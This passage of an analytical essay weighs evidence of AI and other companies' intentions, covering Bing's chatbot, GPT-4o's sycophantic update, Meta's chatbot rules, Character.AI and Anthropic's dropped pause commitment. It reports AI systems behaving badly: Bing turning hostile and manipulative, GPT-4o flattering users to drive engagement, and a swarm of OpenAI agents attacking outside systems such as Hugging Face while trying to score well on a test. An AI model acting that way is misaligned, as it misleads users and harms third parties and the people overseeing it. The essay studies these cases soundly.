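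Suppose an indifferent company that privately learns of a serious risk would actively hide it with probability 0.5, and a cautious one with probability 0.05. Hiding it should then raise an observer's belief that the company is indifferent from 50% to about 91%. In the earlier calculations, persistence under strong public pressure raised it to 80%. Now suppose that either kind of company has an even chance of doubting the risk, and that doubters would hide the finding with probability 0.2 because they expect outsiders to misread it. Hiding it then raises the belief to 74%, compared with 57% for persistence with the same chance of doubt. These probabilities are invented, but hiding would stop being the stronger evidence of indifference only if cautious companies hid dangers fairly often.

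Companies that intend no harm sometimes hide things too. The manager who removed the word "stall" in 2005 worked for a department that did not think the stalls were dangerous, so the omission shows a wish to avoid the regulator rather than knowledge that people would die. The engineer who kept the old part number in 2006 hid a repair that made new cars safer. Open-source maintainers can protect users by fixing flaws quietly. An observer therefore has to ask what a company hid and whether hiding it protected anyone besides the company. DuPont's reassurances to its workers did not, because they kept the workers from protecting themselves.

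Silence is much weaker evidence than deception. Companies keep most of their test results private, including harmless ones, and Ford did not need a plan to leave its crash tests unpublished. If 80% of indifferent companies and 40% of cautious ones would stay silent about an early, uncertain finding, silence should raise an observer's belief that a company is indifferent from 50% to only 67%.

### Why archives mislead

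Outsiders seldom see a company's records unless someone already suspects it of wrongdoing. The tobacco documents came out through lawsuits, a 1998 settlement with American states and action by Congress. The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained the PFAS documents while suing DuPont. Nobody makes a company release its files if it kept a product on sale for good reasons and never faced a serious lawsuit.

This makes persistence look like a better sign of indifference than it is. Suppose 100 companies persist after a risk becomes public, and half of them are indifferent. If lawsuits open the records of 20 indifferent companies but only 5 of the others, 80% of the companies with open records will be indifferent. The four cases here illustrate how the inference can succeed or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

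The company documents that reach the public are often those that helped one side. Gaber and colleagues had only 39 documents, though the companies must have produced millions, and they acknowledge the small number as a limitation. Valukas's team had far more, but it was working for GM. Hindsight bias can also make an early warning in the files look clearer than it was.

A document's intended reader matters too. The Pinto memo was an argument addressed to a regulator, so it is poor evidence of how Ford's designers thought. *Tobacco Company Efforts* describes a 772-page scientific book on nicotine that Philip Morris commissioned and sent to a public health committee in 2000. The book acknowledged some of the company's funding, but not that Philip Morris lawyers had helped revise its chapters. Anyone reading it to learn what the company's scientists believed would partly be reading the work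 of its lawyers. The same caution applies to records from AI companies.

Other evidence never gets written down. Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Valukas found that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees", but could not work out who had made the decisions. If a company's archive contains no damaging memo, the company may have known nothing, or its staff may have learned not to write things down.

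## AI products kept or changed after reported harm

Courts and official inquiries eventually opened the files of the cigarette makers, DuPont, GM and Ford. For AI products, the evidence of what companies knew still comes mainly from reporters' interviews, leaked documents and the companies' own accounts. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI each changed a chatbot or its rules after publicity about harmful behaviour. In at least three of these cases, the change alone would have made the company's earlier conduct look better than it was.

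### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI, in which it had invested billions. Within days, users found that the chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations. It also told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft quickly limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

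A user in India had complained about the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, about two and a half months before the launch, so the later fix doesn't show that Microsoft learned of the fault only after launch. The chatbot had called the user "irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison linked to the thread and observed that it showed all the faults that had just come to light.

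Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft spent months adjusting its chatbot models to stop replies like those in the complaints. A spokesperson said that "Sydney", the name in the complaints, was an old code name for a feature that used earlier models, and that Microsoft had applied what it learned from them to the new Bing. Managers may therefore have believed that they had solved the problem. If so, they learned something new from the hostile replies in February, and set the limit partly for that reason and not only because of the press coverage.

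Two facts weaken this defence. The earlier complaints already described trouble after long conversations, according to Windows Central, so Microsoft could have launched with a limit and relaxed it later. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the technology site techyes. The report said OpenAI warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot that used an unfinished version of GPT-4, its newest language model, and said the strange replies might take time to reduce. Microsoft went ahead, and then needed months of work to allow long conversations again.

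In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published further evidence from an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft had denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but confirmed that they did after *The New Yorker*'s article appeared.

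In a 2023 statement on its safety practices, Microsoft said that the joint board reviewed powerful models before their first release and had reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test. But someone who relied on the statement would have thought Microsoft was more careful than it was. The denial is harder to interpret, since the spokesperson may not have known which model the test used. It also concerned the model's name, which a company could want to keep secret for commercial reasons.

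Skipping the board is better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than the limit it set in February, because nobody outside was watching in 2022 and the board existed to catch problems of this kind. But skipping it does not prove that Microsoft would have launched the chatbot worldwide if it had expected the chatbot to be openly hostile to users, because a small test is easier to stop than a full release.

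### Whether Bing's behaviour was a warning

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses Bing to question whether people will take AI risks seriously after a "warning shot", a failure that reveals a danger without doing serious damage. Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, an observer can always decide that the danger was overblown. Early failures also tend to look clumsy. Bing's threats seemed funny because the chatbot had no means of carrying them out, and people made jokes and songs about them.

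According to Gwern, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, considered the behaviour a bug that engineers could easily patch. Gwern thinks the patches did not address the underlying problem. This disagreement affects both whether Microsoft believed the warning and whether its response counts as a change of course. Microsoft changed course within days if the fault was that Bing insulted people in long chats. But if the fault was that nobody knew how to give a language model a dependable character, Microsoft persisted, because it kept the product running and only made the bad behaviour rarer.

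Even allowing for hindsight, a company can identify some warnings in advance by writing down before a launch which results would make it stop. Some safety policies try to do this. Microsoft's critics would have a stronger case if the company had promised to stop over hostile replies. Without such a promise, they have to show that a careful company would have seen the November complaint as a sign of something serious without knowing what happened later.

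### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Bing's behaviour prompted a discussion inside OpenAI about how badly behaved models might manipulate people. Their *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Two years after the Bing episode, OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

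On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and users mocked it at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. An observer could reasonably have inferred that OpenAI had not known about the flattery and would not have released the update if it had.

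According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update passed its automated tests and did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers' doubts were a warning, but perhaps a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers have vague doubts about 80% of harmful updates and 40% of harmless ones. Their doubts would then raise the chance that an update is harmful from 10% to only 18%. A company could therefore release an update despite such doubts without being indifferent to harm. Whether OpenAI should have done so depends on how bad the harm could have been and what problems a delay would have caused.

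Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI described. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, and the messages would show how clear the team had been. Four employees also said that the winning version had made users more likely to return each day, a measure that had become important to the company.

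OpenAI had other reasons to look for sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, received many emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had, and he asked colleagues to investigate. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI did not require its updates to pass one. That may have been a deliberate choice, but OpenAI had begun work on a test, so it seems to have given the work low priority rather than decided against it.

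The quick rollback also left much of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to a late March version, which it described as more balanced, but Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and this was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The facial-analysis companies had similarly corrected the task that auditors tested and left large errors in another task.

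OpenAI's choice to return to the March version is more revealing than its decision to withdraw the April one. It gave up little by withdrawing an update that users were ridiculing. Going back further would have meant giving up something it valued, and it declined to do so even though it knew of the fault. OpenAI put measurable performance ahead of concerns about the model's character both before and after the publicity.

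### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) credits the model's fans with saving it.

Critics could cite this as proof that OpenAI never cared about the risk. By then it had evidence that some users were at risk. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT had studied emotional attachment by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and running a month-long experiment with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show that ChatGPT caused them. By June 2025, OpenAI's safety team was working on protections for vulnerable users.

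But the return of GPT-4o is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done had it known of the risk when it first released the model in May 2024. Users became attached to the model only because it was released, and by August 2025 taking it away would have hurt some of them. The public pressure was also unusual, because the loudest customers punished OpenAI for removing a risk.

The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It may matter more that, according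 to the suit, OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who sought copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI could not convincingly claim that it had been unable to block those conversations. In a court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

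Over the following months, OpenAI added alerts for parents and prompts to take a break, and an October update helped the model recognise distress. But that month Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition was stronger than ever. A memo linked to this message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley had also overseen the April update, so this evidence concerns the same manager and the same measure of success. It suggests that OpenAI's interest in growth lasted through the bad publicity, but not that the company was indifferent to harm, since it was also adding safeguards.

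An older episode counts in OpenAI's favour. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and some users became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. Staff argued over whether to allow such uses. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. So OpenAI once restricted a risky use before there was much public outcry, though the reporters do not say that it split from Replika over safety. The restriction also put far less of OpenAI's business at risk, because Replika was one customer among many, whereas by 2025 a talkative, affectionate chatbot was OpenAI's main product. In late 2025, OpenAI planned to lift the ban on adult content for adult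 users.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had the 800 million users reported a few months earlier. OpenAI therefore had much less to lose by retiring the model than it would have had in August, and lawsuits had made keeping it riskier, so even a company indifferent to harm would have had good reason to retire it.

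Lawsuits may produce better evidence. Their claims are allegations, but lawyers can use the suits to demand the messages and test results from before the April update. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a joint proceeding in San Francisco. A motion in that proceeding discusses eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A federal judge separately allowed a suit over two other deaths to go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). At least eight states sued in October 2026, claiming that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two months earlier, but the states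 doubt that it is much safer.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

The best evidence of Meta's earlier choice is "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal rules about what its chatbots could say, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. One example, according to The Decoder (2025), allowed a chatbot to describe an eight-year-old's body as a "treasure".

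Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, as Global News reported, said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta said that including them had been an error. It made the change before most of the public had heard of the problem, but it already knew a story was coming.

The speed of the removal barely helps show whether the passages were an error. Suppose Meta's reviewers either missed the passages or read and accepted them, and an observer considers the two equally likely. A company that had missed them would delete them as soon as a reporter called, say with probability 0.99. One that had accepted them would almost certainly do the same, say with probability 0.98, because deleting them takes little effort and keeping them would be disastrous. Seeing the removal should lower the observer's belief that Meta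 had accepted the passages from 50% to 49.7%.

The document's contents are more useful. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts pointed out in a letter to Meta that the document gave repeated examples involving children, although the company was supposed to bar children below its minimum age from its platforms. Several worked examples suggest that somebody thought about the subject, whereas a single bad sentence might have been a mistake. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Markey also stressed that Meta had not changed the rules until Reuters exposed them.

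The word "error" could still be accurate in one sense. Several departments can approve a 200-page document without each reviewer reading every example, and each may assume that another has checked the difficult parts. The person who wrote the passage would then have made a deliberate choice that senior staff never noticed. The approval therefore doesn't show that everyone who signed the document accepted romantic talk with children, though it would be wrong to call the whole episode an accident. An approval process that let this through would also be evidence of how much care Meta took.

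Drafts of the rules could show which explanation is right. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri demanded every draft, marked-up version and final version, along with the names of those who approved them (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). If an early draft forbade the conversations and a later one allowed them, somebody decided to make the change. A lawyer's comment questioning the passage would be even stronger evidence against an oversight. An example that stayed in every draft without comment would support Meta's explanation.

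Meta first deleted a passage, which changed only its instructions to staff. It later changed the product itself by training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder. Because Meta made this change while senators were asking questions, it is weak evidence of what the company would have done if the document had stayed private.

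### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, let people create and talk to chatbots with the personalities of celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who believed he had fallen in love with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company did not offer help or alert her when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

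The company made several changes over the next two years, under quite different kinds of pressure.

| Change | What had happened first | Did anyone compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate version for under-18s and reports for parents, by September 2025 | The Garcia lawsuit and press coverage | No |
| Removal of chatbots imitating Disney characters, 2025 | A legal demand from Disney | Disney could have sued |
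| End of open-ended chat for under-18s, announced October 2025 | More lawsuits, orders for information from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a Senate bill | No, but a ban looked possible |
| Settlements with several families, early 2026 | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm | The company chose to settle rather than face trial |
| Bankruptcy and a planned sale, October 2026 | Heavy losses and legal claims | Largely a matter of money |

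The most important change was the end of open-ended chat for minors. Character.AI called it "the right thing to do", and no law yet required it. But the month before, the FTC had ordered the company to explain how it protected minors, and the day before, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, as MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* notes. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, but did not mention the lawsuits or any internal safety research, according to Dupré in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*. If the company was acting on its own findings, the announcement was an obvious place to say so, though its lawyers may have preferred that it did not.

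We can learn more from the year before the ban. The company took only about four weeks to remove the feature once it decided to, so it could have done so soon after the Garcia lawsuit. Instead, it added safeguards and kept the chats open to teenagers. It therefore persisted despite having considerable freedom to change, although adding safeguards was more than simple inaction.

The main alternative to indifference is that managers thought the product was safe enough. In August 2025 the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers made clear it was only entertainment. A chief executive has reason to defend his product in public, but a parent who lets a small child use an app probably does not think it dangerous. His remark is therefore better evidence than a press release that he sincerely did not believe in the danger.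 Two months later he announced the ban. Either he had changed his mind quickly or the pressure had become too great, and it is unclear from the company's statement which.

This reveals little about what the founders expected. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired them in 2024, and Anand became chief executive only in June 2025. The ban therefore shows what a new manager did under pressure. Even the year in which the company kept the app open to teenagers was partly under different leaders from those who first let them use it. Establishing what the founders expected would require messages and test results from when teenagers were first allowed on the app. The families' lawsuits allege recklessness, but the allegations alone don't establish what anyone knew.

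Bankruptcy is even weaker evidence of intentions. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing and staff costs, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If it had closed, both teenagers and adults would have lost the chatbots, but that would not have shown that the company had changed its mind. The company also hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy, which, combined with the settlements, could mean fewer internal documents come out at trial.

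### Comparing the changes with the earlier choices

The evidence about each company's earlier choice ranges from a written rule at Meta to little more than allegations at Character.AI. Comparing this evidence with what each company did later shows where an observer would have misjudged the earlier choice.

| Product | Conduct after publicity | Best evidence of the earlier choice | Do they match? |
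|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | Limited conversations within days | Launched without the limit despite complaints and OpenAI's warning | No, the later conduct looks more cautious |
| GPT-4o, April update | Began withdrawing it within days | Released it despite testers' doubts | No, the later conduct looks more cautious |
| GPT-4o, March version | Restored it despite known sycophancy | Put user ratings and performance ahead of testers' doubts in April | Yes |
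| Meta's chatbot rules | Deleted the passages once a reporter asked | Several departments had approved them | No, unless the reviewers missed them |
| Character.AI | Kept open-ended chat for minors for about a year, then ended it | Mostly allegations about what the company knew | Unknown |

The mismatches all involve changes that hurt the company less than the bad publicity they ended. Microsoft could shorten conversations without withdrawing Bing, OpenAI had an older model ready, and Meta only had to delete some text. In the one clear match, a safer choice would have required the company to give up something it wanted to keep. Observers can therefore learn more by asking what a company left in place after the first fix, and what it would have lost by removing it.

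The evidence about the companies' earlier choices is also limited. Microsoft had a forum complaint and OpenAI had a tester's unease, but neither was enough to know that people would be harmed. The evidence covers only their response to uncertain warnings, and they might have chosen differently if the warnings had been clear. Meta's case is unusual because the risk was written into its rules, so whoever wrote those passages did not need a test, a complaint or a lawsuit to learn what they allowed.

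## AI developers' safety policies and their response to published warnings

In the chatbot cases, companies had written little about what they would do if a serious fault turned up later. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy for graver dangers, such as models that could help someone make biological weapons. The policy set out what the company would do when its models reached dangerous capabilities. Critics can compare Anthropic's later conduct with what it wrote before those dangers arrived, but they still have to work out how firmly it intended to follow the policy.

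### The 2023 commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with each level requiring stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. According to wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

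The policy had little detail about the most dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left Level 4 and above largely undefined because it expected some safeguards at those levels to be too hard for one company, and hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help coordinate. If this is accurate, Anthropic never expected to face the hardest pauses alone. But it gave this account while dropping the commitment, when it had a reason to make the original promise look conditional. Drafts and emails from 2023 would be better evidence because they could show what Anthropic thought when it made the promise, just as the Supreme Court cared about what pharmacies thought when they submitted their claims.

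In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This view is consistent with a sincere promise to pause once models became dangerous, but it suggests that he saw a pause as useful only if there was something to do with the time.

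Anthropic loosened its safety policy before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. It cut the score again a year later, to 1.7.

In May 2025, however, Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards, including filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. It says that it took the precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the cost was reasonable. So Anthropic kept its promise at least once when doing so was affordable and nobody outside the company could have proved that the threshold had been passed.

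### Dropping the pause in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding, and regular reports on the risks of its models.

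Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

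Other statements put more weight on rivals. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

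Ambiguous thresholds explain why Anthropic dropped the pause only when combined with competition. A company unsure whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2025. Ambiguity matters mainly because it makes rivals and governments harder to persuade, which leaves a cautious company more likely to pause alone.

Anthropic changed the rules before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody can observe whether it would have paused. It could have kept its promise to pause and defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Openly withdrawing the promise was more honest than making it meaningless, though still easier than keeping it.

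A rough calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much can be inferred from the withdrawal. Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic either meant to stop even if it had to do so alone, meant to stop as long as others were likely to follow, or never meant to stop if doing so would hurt the company. Suppose also that an observer considers these three possibilities equally likely.

| What Anthropic meant in 2023 | Chance of adopting the Level 3 safeguards despite doubt | Chance of dropping the pause by 2026 | Belief after both events |
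|---|---|---|---|
| To stop even if alone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15% |
| To stop if others were likely to follow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Never to accept a costly stop | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

Dropping the pause is strong evidence against an unconditional promise. But it barely helps distinguish a conditional promise from an empty one, because Anthropic would probably have dropped either when its rivals kept going. In this example, most of the evidence for telling those two apart comes from the safeguards of 2025.

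### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

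The delay looks much like the 2023 policy's requirement to hold up training until safety caught up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out.

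The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days.

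These estimates measure how much time the world gains, but what we can infer about Anthropic's priorities depends on what the delay cost the company. A company could give up a great deal of revenue and still slow the field by only a few days. The delay could also achieve its stated aim of making the weights harder to steal without slowing dangerous capabilities at all.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not punish the delay much, but the rise does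 not show how they judged it because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It concedes that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. That filing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay to get the headlines of 30 November, though it may have had the share sale in mind when it decided to delay.

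Other steps may have been greater sacrifices. Anthropic moved over 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Tech Trenches recounts that Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic was holding back a model in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. That suggests it was still willing to hold back but wanted to decide for itself when.

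The delay is weaker evidence about intentions in 2023. Amodei led Anthropic throughout, so unlike at Character.AI, a change of leaders does not spoil the comparison. But he says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score well on a test. He may therefore have had quite different intentions three years earlier.

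### Does the record expose Anthropic's priorities?

The critic of Anthropic quoted near the start says that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push forward the most advanced AI, then released models that did. The critic also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy and lobbying against strong regulation, and asks readers how likely all this would be if the leaders cared most about winning the race, and how likely if they were as trustworthy as they appear. The critic is right to ask for this likelihood ratio, but went looking for failings, so the list is weaker evidence than a complete record would be.

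In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement with a similar verdict, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the decision to drop the pause. The verdict doesn't establish what Anthropic intended, because the company could be sincere and still be dangerous if no company knows how to build such systems safely.

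Anthropic cites its conduct in its defense. Amodei admits many mistakes but says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi considers the record mixed, saying that Anthropic has sometimes made the right choice despite the sacrifice, sometimes failed to, and sometimes had little choice.

### Did beliefs change, or the meaning of the promise?

In an online argument, an OpenAI employee rejected the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic are untrustworthy. The employee said that the leaders of every AI company had updated their views as the field changed. OpenAI, for instance, had once expected never to have more than 200 employees. On this view, a company's failure to ever revise its plans would be a sign that it had learned nothing.

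Another participant, more sympathetic to Anthropic than most, argued that outsiders often fail to distinguish between a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override, and a solemn vow. Much of the anger at Anthropic concerned one line in a blog post and what people remembered from conversations. Critics replied that many people had separately come away with the same impression, that this impression benefited Anthropic, and that a company that changes its mind owes people an explanation.

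This defence works better for the impressions than for the safety policy. The commitment to pause was a published rule that Anthropic used to persuade other companies to adopt similar ones, so it was more than a passing intention. But Anthropic also planned from the start to revise the policy, and in February 2026 it publicly explained the change, as its critics had said a responsible company would. The policy therefore looks most like a commitment that Anthropic thought events could override. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic in 2023 considered competition one of those events.

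A change in a developer's beliefs should also show in what it says or does. Anthropic's leaders were still warning that AI was dangerous when it dropped the pause, which suggests that it had not come to think the danger was smaller. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In most of the earlier cases, the developer might have persisted because it doubted the warning. Anthropic issues the warnings itself, so the belief that changed must be about what a pause by one company would achieve.

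### Does competition leave any choice?

That belief is central to the third explanation, competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July saying that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

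A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical example of this reasoning, in which Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic's trust in its own judgment. If three companies each believed that things would go better if they developed AI than if a rival did, all three would keep racing, and at least two of them would be wrong.

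The competition explanation also has to account for the times when companies slowed down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios, and Anthropic later chose its six-week delay. So companies can pause briefly despite competition, at least if they are near the front. Competition is a better excuse for refusing an indefinite pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

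A company that keeps developing AI only because its rivals do should welcome rules that bind everyone. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores doubts that AI companies welcome such rules. Axios reports that he accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders called for restraint. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. This does not answer the accusation, because a company can adopt voluntary safeguards and still oppose mandatory ones.

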